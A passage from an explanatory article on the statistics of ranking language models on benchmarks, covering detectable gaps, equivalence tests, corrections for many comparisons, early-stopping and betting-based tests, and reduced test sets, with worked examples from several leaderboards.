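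Every gap is smaller than the test set can reliably detect. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gap is smaller than the 1.1 points that a single task is worth. The scores match 234 and 233 successes in 267 attempts (three per task), so the two models appear to differ by one successful attempt.

Several attempts per task lower the minimum detectable gap, but not enough to detect a 3-point gap with 66 tasks. Even with unlimited attempts, that would require an instance noise ω² below 0.0076, about a twelfth of the value assumed for the running example.

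The top two models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 are 3 points apart, and Snorkel AI reports margins of error of 3.1 and 2.9 points for their scores. These margins reflect only the variation between runs, and Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's error bars for leaving out the variation from the choice of tasks. Even on these 66 tasks alone, the 3-point lead is not significant, because the margin of error for the difference between the two scores is about 4.2 points (√(3.1² + 2.9²)).

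On SWE-bench Pro, the confidence intervals for the top two models overlap, so Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, ranks both first. Comparing separate intervals is too strict for models scored on the same instances, but a paired test probably wouldn't separate these two either. The 2.4-point lead would be significant only if the correlation between the models' per-instance results were above about 0.77.

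Small sets can still separate models that are far apart. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the 23 listed entries range from 11.2% to 64.8%. The leader is more than 20 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in eighth place, which is enough to detect even with one attempt per task. There is also some evidence that the broad order is stable. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re fixed defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of 19 agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958. That corresponds to agents moving by about one and a half places, which matters little across 19 agents but a lot when comparing the top two. The two versions share 61 unchanged tasks, so the result does not show how the agents would rank on new ones.

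### The case for small sets of hard tasks

When Terminal-Bench's developers released version 3.0, they argued that they needed harder tasks because models' scores were too close together at the top of the old benchmark. The results support them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are 0.4 points apart on version 2.1 and 6.6 points apart on version 4.0. If those were the true gaps, ranking the two models would take about 60,000 tasks like those in version 2.1 but only about 430 like those in version 4.0. Some of the wider gap may come from the software used to run the models, which was the same for both on version 2.1 but different on 4.0.

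Version 4.0 also dropped two tasks because the newest models from every family solved them five times out of five. Dropping them did not make those models harder to rank, but 430 is still more than six times the 66 tasks that remain.

Wang argues that a very small sample is enough for very hard tasks only while success is almost impossible. A model cannot solve such tasks by guessing, so a success is very informative, though nearly all attempts fail and provide no information. If a model solved a famous open problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one, and Wang suggests that this intuition may explain why people accept agent benchmarks with fewer than 100 tasks. But once models start solving some of the tasks, their results vary from task to task as they do on any other test, and the usual sample sizes apply.

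Wang's reply is convincing for ranking two models, because one success cannot show that a model would succeed more often than a rival on the next hundred tasks. The intuition is still right that one success can show that a model can do something no earlier model could.

On MBABench, the scores correspond to 16 of 101 tasks solved for GPT-6 Astra and 8 for Claude Fable 5.1. If Astra solved all eight of Fable's tasks and eight more, its lead is clearly significant. If the two models solved entirely different tasks, Astra won 16 disagreements and lost 8, which is not significant. The lead is significant (by the mid-p test) only if at least four tasks were solved by both models, and the average scores do not show how many were.

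Wang also compares benchmarks with job interviews, where the interviewer learns a lot from a few hard questions by seeing how the candidate solves them. An agent may work for hours on a task and receive only a pass or a fail. Wang argues that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, each task will have to provide more information. Partial credit is one way to get it, since differences between two models' scores usually vary less with graded scoring than with right/wrong scoring.

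### Reading a non-significant result

Suppose A leads B by 4 points on 100 instances, with a standard error of 5.7. The lead is not significant, but the models may still differ. The 95% confidence interval runs from −7 to +15 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from a 7-point lead for B to a 15-point lead for A. The minimum detectable gap is 16 points, so the test would probably have missed even a large difference. Reporting both the interval and the minimum detectable gap lets readers see how little the test can tell them about which model is better.

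In *Memory Canonicalization*, Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) tested whether rewriting an AI system's stored notes to remove ambiguity makes three language models interpret them more consistently. On 172 notes, the agreement score rose by 0.009 (interval −0.014 to 0.033, p = 0.46). They calculated a minimum detectable effect of about 0.033 and concluded that their data could not distinguish a small effect from none. In smaller samples examined during data collection, agreement had seemed to improve consistently, but the full analysis did not confirm this.

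They also estimate that detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many notes. The arithmetic is correct, but 0.009 is mostly noise, so it is a poor target for planning a larger study.

**Power at the observed gap.** A common mistake after a non-significant result is to calculate the test's power as if the observed gap were the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this "observed power" depends only on the p-value, so using it to say that the test "had low power" only repeats that the result was not significant. A result with p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and for this kind of test any less significant result has less. A result with p = 0.38 has an observed power of about 14%, whether the test set has 100 instances or 100,000.

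Hoenig and Heisey also warn against a subtler mistake, which is to conclude from a nonsignificant result that the true gap must be smaller than the minimum detectable gap. Suppose A leads by 11 points on the 100 instances, just short of significance. The minimum detectable gap is 16 points, but the confidence interval extends to 22. A true gap of 20 points is therefore compatible with the data, although the test would have detected a gap that large more than 90% of the time.

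Reasoning from power can even lead to the opposite of what the evidence supports. Suppose A leads by 4 points in two comparisons on 500 instances, one with ρ = 0 and one with ρ = 0.3. The comparison with ρ = 0.3 gives better evidence that the models differ, because its p-value is lower (0.12 against 0.19). But it also has more power, with a minimum detectable gap of 7.2 points against 8.6, so the power argument treats its failure to find a difference as better evidence that the models are tied.

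The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true difference between the two models that the test set could reliably detect. The confidence interval gives the range of differences consistent with the observed scores. If there is room to report only one, the interval is more useful.

Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that critics treat power calculations as always good before a study and always suspect after it. It is right that the timing doesn't matter. Gelman and Carlin also recommend calculations after the data are in, but with a gap taken from outside the study. An evaluator who takes the target gap between two models from a small pilot makes the same mistake as one who takes it from the finished test.

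### Showing that two models are tied

An evaluator who wants to show that two models perform equally well, for example to justify switching to a cheaper one, can use an *equivalence test*. It can show that the gap between the models is smaller than some margin, though no test can show that the gap is exactly zero. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small test set produces one for almost any pair.

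Hoenig and Heisey describe a simple equivalence test by Schuirmann. The evaluator chooses a margin in advance, such as 1 point, and builds a 90% confidence interval for the gap between the models, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed gap. If the whole interval lies between −1 and +1, the evaluator can conclude at the 5% level that the models are within 1 point of each other. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap above +1 and one to rule out a gap below −1.

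The table applies this to three of Kotawala's pairs, with intervals calculated from the numbers of disagreements.

| Pair | Instances | Gap | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Tied within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B, HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.46 | 0.049 | 0.08 to 0.84 | Yes |
| Arcee-Blitz and Homer-Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.08 | 0.85 | −0.65 to 0.82 | Yes |
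| Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B, Winogrande | 1,267 | 0.08 | 0.95 | −1.9 to 2.1 | No |

The Winogrande pair has the highest p-value but the weakest evidence of a tie, because the test set is small. The HellaSwag pair differs significantly by the large-sample test and is also equivalent within 1 point. Both can hold because the gap is probably above zero and almost certainly too small to matter, which is more useful to know than whether p is 0.049 or 0.054. The MMLU-Pro result assumes independent questions. Accounting for the grouping of questions by subject makes its interval more than three times as wide, and we can no longer conclude that the pair is equivalent within 1 point.

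An equivalence test needs its own sample size. The observed gap must be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin on both sides. If the true gap is zero, this happens 80% of the time when the margin m is 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors, so

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² σ_D²/m² ≈ 8.56 σ_D²/m²

For two models that both score 62.5%, with ρ = 0.3, σ_D² is 0.328. Showing that their scores differ by less than 5 points takes about 1,120 instances. A 2-point margin takes about 7,000, and a 1-point margin about 28,000. Any true gap between the models raises these numbers. With a gap of 2 points, the 5-point margin takes about 2,250 instances. If the evaluator just has to show that a cheaper model is at most 5 points worse, only one of the two tests is needed, and about 810 instances are enough when the models are equal.

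Some evaluators instead declare a tie when the difference is not significant and the test had enough power to detect a gap as large as the margin. Hoenig and Heisey show that this rule becomes harder to satisfy as the data improve. Suppose the true gap is 1 point and the margin is 5. On 1,028 instances, the evaluator usually declares a tie, because the observed gap rarely exceeds the limit of about 3.5 points. On 10,000 instances, the limit falls to about 1.1 points and the evaluator fails to declare a tie about 42% of the time, even though the larger test set gives much stronger evidence that the gap is well below 5 points. An equivalence test on the 10,000 instances would almost always declare the tie.

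## Ranking more than two models and stopping early

The calculations so far assume one comparison between two models and one look at the results, after all the instances have been scored. Leaderboards break both assumptions because they rank many models and people read them while results are still arriving. Each extra pair of models compared, and each extra look at the results, makes it more likely that some gap will appear significant by chance, and guarding against that takes more instances.

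### How many comparisons a table makes

A table that ranks K models contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ten models make 45. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at α = 5% would produce about two false winners on average. The chance of at least one false winner in the table is the *family-wise error rate*. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions 2,000 times and found at least one significant difference among the six pairs in 19% of the runs. Six independent tests would give 26%, but the rate is lower here because false positives tend to occur together in pairs that share a model.

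The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides α by the number of comparisons, m. It works because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however correlated they are. In the formula for N*, the correction replaces z_{α/2} with the larger z_{α/(2m)}:

N* = (z_{α/(2m)} + z_β)² σ_D² / δ²

The number of comparisons, m, depends on the claim. It is K − 1 if the claim is only that each model beats the one directly below it, and K(K − 1)/2 if readers may compare any two models. The table shows both cases for a 5-point gap in the running example (A at 65%, B at 60%, ρ = 0.3).

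| Models | Neighbour comparisons | N* for neighbours | All pairs | N* for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,028 | 1 | 1,028 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,460 | 10 | 1,743 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,710 | 45 | 2,203 |
| 20 | 19 | 1,940 | 190 | 2,640 |

Going from 10 to 20 models quadruples the number of pairs, but correcting for the extra pairs raises N* by only a fifth. Crowding has a larger effect. If the models are spread evenly between 50% and 70%, neighbours are 2.2 points apart with ten models and 1.05 points apart with twenty, and the smaller gap alone multiplies the instances needed to separate them by about 4.5.

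Comparing only neighbouring models in the ranking also leaves some useful claims untested. For example, the first and third models may differ significantly even if neither differs significantly from the second.

**Holm's method** keeps the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and loses less power. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. For Kotawala's nine pairs of neighbours on MMLU-Pro, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0056, and five pairs pass. The sixth smallest p-value, for ultiima-72B-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, is 0.0072, which passes Holm's threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The next p-value, 0.096, fails.

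**False-discovery control** is looser and limits the expected share of false claims among the claims made. The usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then accepts the k results with the smallest p-values. On the nine MMLU-Pro pairs it accepts the same six as Holm's method. If a table supports 20 claims at α = 5%, a reader should expect up to one of them to be false. That is tolerable when screening many models, but less so when a paper announces one winner. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way, and pairs that share a model may not be. Kotawala leaves a sample-size formula that allows for this to future work.

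Kotawala's 40 comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard show what a large family costs. Bonferroni raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, so the required N rises by a factor of

(3.23 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.11

The correction raises the number of unresolved pairs, those with test sets too small for 80% power, from 11 to 14 of 40. Two of the three added pairs are 2 to 5 points apart, which brings the unresolved count in that range from four to six of ten. The third is one of the 17 pairs between 5 and 15 points apart, and it needed 65% of its test set before the correction and needs 137% after it.

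On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten need more questions than the benchmark has, with or without a correction for nine comparisons. Kotawala writes that these four verdicts also stand after correcting for all 45 pairs among the top ten, which multiplies the required number of questions, N*, by 2.14. They do, but a fifth pair, Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, then needs about 12,400 questions, and the benchmark has 12,032.

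### One statistical model for all the competitors

Mandujano Reyes (August 2026) suggests analysing all the models together instead of pair by pair. The analysis treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect for the model, an effect for the question and leftover noise. Including the question effect removes the difficulty that all the models share, just as subtracting two models' scores does. With two models, this analysis gives exactly the paired t-test.

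With more than two models, the method adds an F-test of whether any of them differ. It estimates the leftover noise from all the models' scores at once, and its more general version can handle missing scores and related questions. In the simulation with four equal models, the F-test was significant in 5.2% of runs, close to the intended 5%, and Bonferroni-corrected pairwise tests were significant in 4.2%.

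In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, accuracies ran from 23.8% to 29.1% and the F-test gave p = 0.0005. An analysis that ignored which question each answer belonged to gave p = 0.013, so accounting for the shared questions matters here as it does for pairs. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without correction, and three still did after Bonferroni or Holm correction. The joint analysis confirmed two of those three but not Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B, which had a p-value of 0.0034 against a cut-off of 0.0033.

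Pairwise tests still need correction after a significant F-test. If one of six models is clearly worse than the rest, the F-test will be significant nearly every time, even if the other five are equal. Mandujano Reyes therefore recommends Tukey's test, which accounts for the overlap between pairs, or Holm or Bonferroni for less regular designs. With ten models, Tukey's test only reduces N* for all pairs from about 2,200 to 2,100.

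The basic joint analysis also assumes that the noise in the gap is about the same for every pair, which is often false on leaderboards. Among Kotawala's MMLU-Pro neighbours, the share of questions on which two models disagree ranges from 0.4% to 26%. A pooled estimate of the noise would be far too large for two variants of one model and too small for two unrelated models. Separate paired tests with Holm's correction are the safer default for a table that contains both kinds of pair.

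### Stopping at the first significant gap

Suppose an evaluator runs two models in batches of 100 instances, tests for a difference at the 5% level after every batch, and stops as soon as one model is significantly ahead. If the models are equally good, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of getting at least one grows with the number of tests. With ten equally spaced tests, it is about 19%. With no limit on the number of tests, it approaches 100%, because the gap measured in standard errors keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed threshold.

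In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models on 2,000 items. They checked the ranking 200 times along the way, using Holm's correction across the pairs at every look. At least one look showed a false difference in 30% of the runs with the exact McNemar test and in 51% with the ordinary paired test. With a single look planned in advance, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%, so correcting for the number of pairs does not prevent the false differences that come from looking repeatedly.

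### Betting on the disagreements

An evaluator who wants to look after every instance can use a test whose guarantee holds at all sample sizes at once. Statisticians call such tests *anytime-valid*. Kotawala's version uses only the discordant instances and works like a gambler's account:

1. The gambler starts with 1 unit of capital and ignores every instance on which the models agree.
2. A bet assumes that A wins some share θ of the disagreements. Each time A wins one, the capital behind that bet is multiplied by 2θ, and each time B wins one, by 2(1 − θ).
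3. Nobody knows the right θ in advance, so the gambler splits the starting unit equally over 98 values, from 0.01 to 0.99 without 0.50, and adds up what the bets are worth.
4. When the total reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%, the evaluator stops and declares the leading model better.

If the models are equally good, A wins each disagreement with probability one half, so the average multiplier is ½ × 2θ + ½ × 2(1 − θ) = 1. Every bet is fair, and the gambler's capital averages 1 whenever the gambler decides to stop. If the capital reached 20 in more than 5% of such comparisons, a gambler who always stopped there would average more than 1 unit, which fair bets do not allow. The false-positive rate therefore stays at or below 5% however often the evaluator looks. (The formal result is Ville's inequality.)

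Checking the results as they arrive requires more evidence than testing once. If A wins every disagreement, the capital is about 16 after seven wins and passes 20 only with the eighth, whereas an exact McNemar test run once needs six wins. In the running example, 1,028 instances contain about 339 disagreements, of which A typically wins 195. A McNemar test planned for that N gives p = 0.006, but the gambler's capital is only about 3.

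Kotawala simulated two pairs of models with gaps of 2.4 and 7.8 points, 600 times each. With the gap set to zero, the method named a winner in 3.5% and 4.3% of runs. With the real gaps, it found the better model in 97–100% of runs and stopped on average at 1.84 to 2.32 times the N* of a fixed test. Other ways of spreading the bets changed the stopping times by at most about 8%.

Early stopping saves instances only when the true gap is clearly larger than the one the evaluator planned for. N* is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a test that needs about twice N* uses the planned number of instances when the true gap is 1.4 to 1.5 times the planned one. An evaluator who planned 1,028 instances for a 5-point gap but was comparing models at 70% and 60% would stop after roughly 450 to 570, if the same multiples apply. If the true gap is the planned 5 points, the evaluator would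 need about twice the planned number. If the models are equal, the test will usually never stop, so the evaluator has to set a maximum in advance and accept that the comparison may end without a winner.

Kotawala counts five of the nine neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro as unresolved under this kind of test, against four with a fixed N. The fifth pair is again Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, whose N* rises 2.15-fold to just above the size of the benchmark. This count is based on planned sample sizes, not on whether each pair's results cross the test's threshold. Kotawala writes that the data for Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz fail to cross the anytime-valid threshold, but Reflection-70B won 1,680 disagreements and lost 1,454, which leaves the gambler with about 78 units, enough for the test to declare it better. Ultiima-72B-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-72B differ at p = 0.007 in a fixed test, but the gambler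 ends with 1.2 units, so the anytime-valid test doesn't separate them.

### A few planned looks

Most evaluators don't need to check after every instance. *Group-sequential* tests, which come from clinical trials, allow a number of checks fixed in advance and raise the cut-off just enough to keep the overall false-positive rate at its intended level. In Pocock's version the cut-off is the same at every check. With five checks it is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the maximum sample size for 80% power is about 23% above N*. When the true gap is close to the planned one, this test needs far fewer instances than the anytime-valid test.

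*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) tests Pocock's method on a leaderboard of 206 models that answer questions about images, with six datasets totaling about 14,400 examples. The paper compares 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models, starting each comparison with 100 examples per dataset and adding examples in batches of 100. When the gap between two models was more than 2 points, the test usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When it was under 1.2 points, the test typically needed the full set, and about 24% of the pairs were still not separated at the end.

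Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, against 55% for a fixed sample of 200 examples per dataset. This comparison favors early stopping a little, because their method could use all 14,400 examples on a difficult pair while the fixed sample had 1,200. The extra data explains the difference. A fixed test on the whole benchmark would probably separate at least as many pairs, and Arviv and colleagues note that a fixed-size test has more power per example. The benefit of early stopping is that it uses fewer examples on the easy pairs.

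One of the framework's stopping rules suits a company deciding whether to replace a working model. It ends the evaluation when the new model is at least 2 points better with 95% confidence, or when that has become unlikely. Over 100 random pairs from the top 15 models, the rule used 63% of the examples on average. The framework does not correct for testing many pairs, so anyone who uses it to rank a whole table of models has to add a correction.

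### Does a Bayesian need to worry about stopping?

Bayesian statisticians start from a *prior*, a distribution of how plausible each possible gap is before seeing the data, then update it with the data. On this view the reason for stopping doesn't matter, because the updated distribution depends only on the prior and the data. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) makes this argument for a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The tool stops running a model on a task once the 97% *credible interval* for its score is narrower than 5 points. This interval is a range that contains the true score with 97% probability, given the prior and the data.

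Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, crossing three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten answers per item. Every run went to completion, and the software recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped 57% to 97% of the answers and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

People who care about error rates ask instead how often they would name a winner if the models were equal. The two positions can conflict over the same data. An evaluator with a flat prior, who treats every gap as equally plausible, finds a 97.5% probability that A is better exactly when A leads by 1.96 standard errors. Stopping at that probability is the same as stopping at the first significant gap, and with equal models and ten looks, an evaluator who does this names a winner 19% of the time.

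A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior gives zero probability to two models being exactly equal. If true gaps were distributed as the prior assumes, statements made with 97.5% probability would be right 97.5% of the time under any stopping rule. This guarantee depends on the prior. A flat prior treats large gaps as normal, but models near the top of a leaderboard are mostly close together.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, press this point against psychologists who had recommended Bayesian tests because they allow free stopping. They find that with default priors, which most applied Bayesian tests use, the protection can break down. Depending on the type of prior, the damage runs from none to quite severe.

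Pilditch's rule is safer than stopping on a lead, because it waits for a narrow interval and ignores which model is ahead. But its intervals can contain the true value less often than intended, which is a weakness for a published ranking. In one of Pilditch's simulations with right/wrong scores, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time contained it about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples, not the stopping rule, and says the guarantee covers the interval's width, not how often it contains the true value.

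The rule also treats each model separately, which can lose the benefit of pairing. If two models each stop at ±2.5 points, the minimum detectable gap between them is about 4.6 points when they are scored on different items, but 3.8 points when they are scored on the same items with ρ = 0.3.

The two positions do agree in the betting test. The gambler's capital is also a *Bayes factor*, the probability of the observed wins under a spread of values for θ divided by their probability under a fair coin. A Bayesian who waits for a Bayes factor of 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, however often they check the results. This guarantee holds because the hypothesis that the models are equal sets θ to exactly one half, so it needs no prior.

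### Ranking a whole table at any time

Khosravi and Huo combine betting with a correction for many pairs. They keep two accounts for each pair, one for "A beats B" and one for "B beats A". On each instance they stake a fixed fraction λ of each account's capital, between 3% and 50%. For instances from an open-ended stream, they multiply the capital by 1 + λD, where D is the paired difference, so the method also handles graded scores.

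The evaluator then lists every possible ordering of the models, including ties. There are 13 orderings for three models and 545,835 for eight. The ordering B > A > C, for instance, contradicts the claims that A beats B, C beats A and C beats B. If that ordering is true, the accounts for those three claims should stay small, so the evaluator discards the ordering once their average reaches 20. The evaluator certifies "A beats B" when every remaining ordering has A above B. Bonferroni would require each of the 30 directed claims among six models to reach 600 on its own account. The ordering method never certifies fewer claims than Bonferroni and sometimes certifies more.

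With six equal models and 200 looks, the method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs. Khosravi and Huo also replayed the results of 395 models on six benchmarks. Among the top twenty models on MMLU, the method had certified half of the 190 true orderings by the halfway point, compared with 2% on Winogrande and none on ARC-Challenge. By the end, it had certified between 82% and 99%, depending on the benchmark.

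The final figures look better than most results on close models because the true order in these runs is the order on the full benchmark. Near the end of the evaluation, few questions remain that could change that order. The result shows that the models are ranked correctly on the benchmark's questions, but the order may not hold on new ones. The method also works for questions drawn from a larger population, but the evidence then builds more slowly.

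Dropping models one by one gives the clearest saving. The method needed 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation to settle whether each of the 395 models belongs in the top three, because most models are far from third place. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, it needed 31%. In a simulation, dropping each model as soon as its status was settled used 22% of the full evaluation, while running all of them until the last one was settled used 84%.

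### Choosing which instances to run

Only instances on which two models score differently help show which is better, so an evaluator would like to run only those. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2012) derives the sampling distribution that gives the significance test the most power when comparing a baseline with a challenger on a fixed budget for labels. This distribution favours instances where the two models' predictions differ.

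If both models' answers are already available and only the marking costs money, the evaluator can skip every question on which the answers are identical. The paired difference on those questions is zero whatever the right answer is, so marking the rest gives the same gap as marking everything.

When running the models is the main expense, the evaluator has to guess where they will differ, and oversampling those questions can bias the estimated gap. Suppose the models disagree on 85% of a contested fifth of the questions, where A leads by 15 points. On the other four fifths, they disagree on 20% and A leads by 2.5 points. The overall gap is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5 points. An evaluator who draws half the test from the contested questions and takes a plain average will get 8.75 points on average.

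Weighting each instance by its share in the population divided by its share in the sample corrects the gap. Here the weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for contested questions and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the others, and the weighted gap is 5 points again. Weighting also adds noise, because a few instances count heavily. With half the test drawn from contested questions, the comparison needs about 1,010 instances, compared with 1,028 for a random sample. With a third, which is close to the best choice, it needs about 910. If the evaluator could predict every disagreement perfectly, it would need about 335, so the reduction depends almost entirely on how good the predictions are.

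*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to human votes on which of two answers is better. A language model predicts which prompts will produce a clear preference, and the method chooses those prompts more often. It tracks the evidence in two betting accounts, one for each model, and multiplies each update by the prompt's weight. The weights keep the chance of naming the worse model below α even if the predictions are useless.

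The method then builds a full ranking with an ordinary sorting algorithm, which needs far fewer comparisons than testing every pair. For 46 models, merge sort needs at most 213 comparisons instead of 1,035. The method also sets a separate error limit for each comparison, with looser limits for those that take a lot of evaluation to settle or hardly affect the ranking.

On three collections of pairwise preferences, two of them from human voters, the sorting methods with these flexible limits used about 7%, 10% and 22% of the available judgments. On the largest leaderboard, their ranking agreed with 60–61% of the votes, compared with 62.6% for a ranking from all the votes and 50% for a random order.

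Most of that saving comes from sorting, early stopping and flexible error limits rather than from choosing prompts. In direct comparisons, the method needed fewer judgments than random prompts in 57% to 59% of trials, where 50% would mean no advantage. An older approach, which picks the prompts where the preference is most uncertain, beat random prompts in only 12% to 38% of trials. The measure of quality also barely penalizes putting two close models in the wrong order, for example when voters prefer A over B 51% of the time, so these results are weak evidence of how reliably the method separates closely matched models.

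### Shortened benchmarks

Some researchers pick a small subset of a benchmark once and reuse it for every model. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on this and related methods. On several well-known benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the items can reproduce results close to those of the full set. They warn that a subset that preserves the overall ranking can still distort the gaps between models or reverse the order of models with similar scores, and they find no reduction that is safe for every benchmark.

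Both findings can hold because the usual measures of agreement between rankings change little when the top two models swap places. If a subset ranks 20 models correctly except for reversing the first two, 189 of the 190 pairs are still in the right order and Spearman's rank correlation is above 0.99, but anyone who used the subset to choose the best model would choose the wrong one.

Evaluating on a random fifth of the instances makes the minimum detectable gap √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large. On MMLU-Pro, this minimum grows from about 1.2 points to 2.8 for two unrelated models that score around 62%. A well-chosen subset can do better than a random one, usually by using earlier models' results to find items that distinguish between models. Ling and colleagues report that this advantage can shrink when the new models are much stronger than the old ones, and that random sampling is sometimes just as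 good.

The survey concludes that methods that stop when the result is clear use far fewer instances on easy comparisons. They may need almost the full benchmark for close models, which matches the sample-size arithmetic. When the remaining items cannot reliably separate two models, Ling and colleagues advise leaving the pair unresolved.
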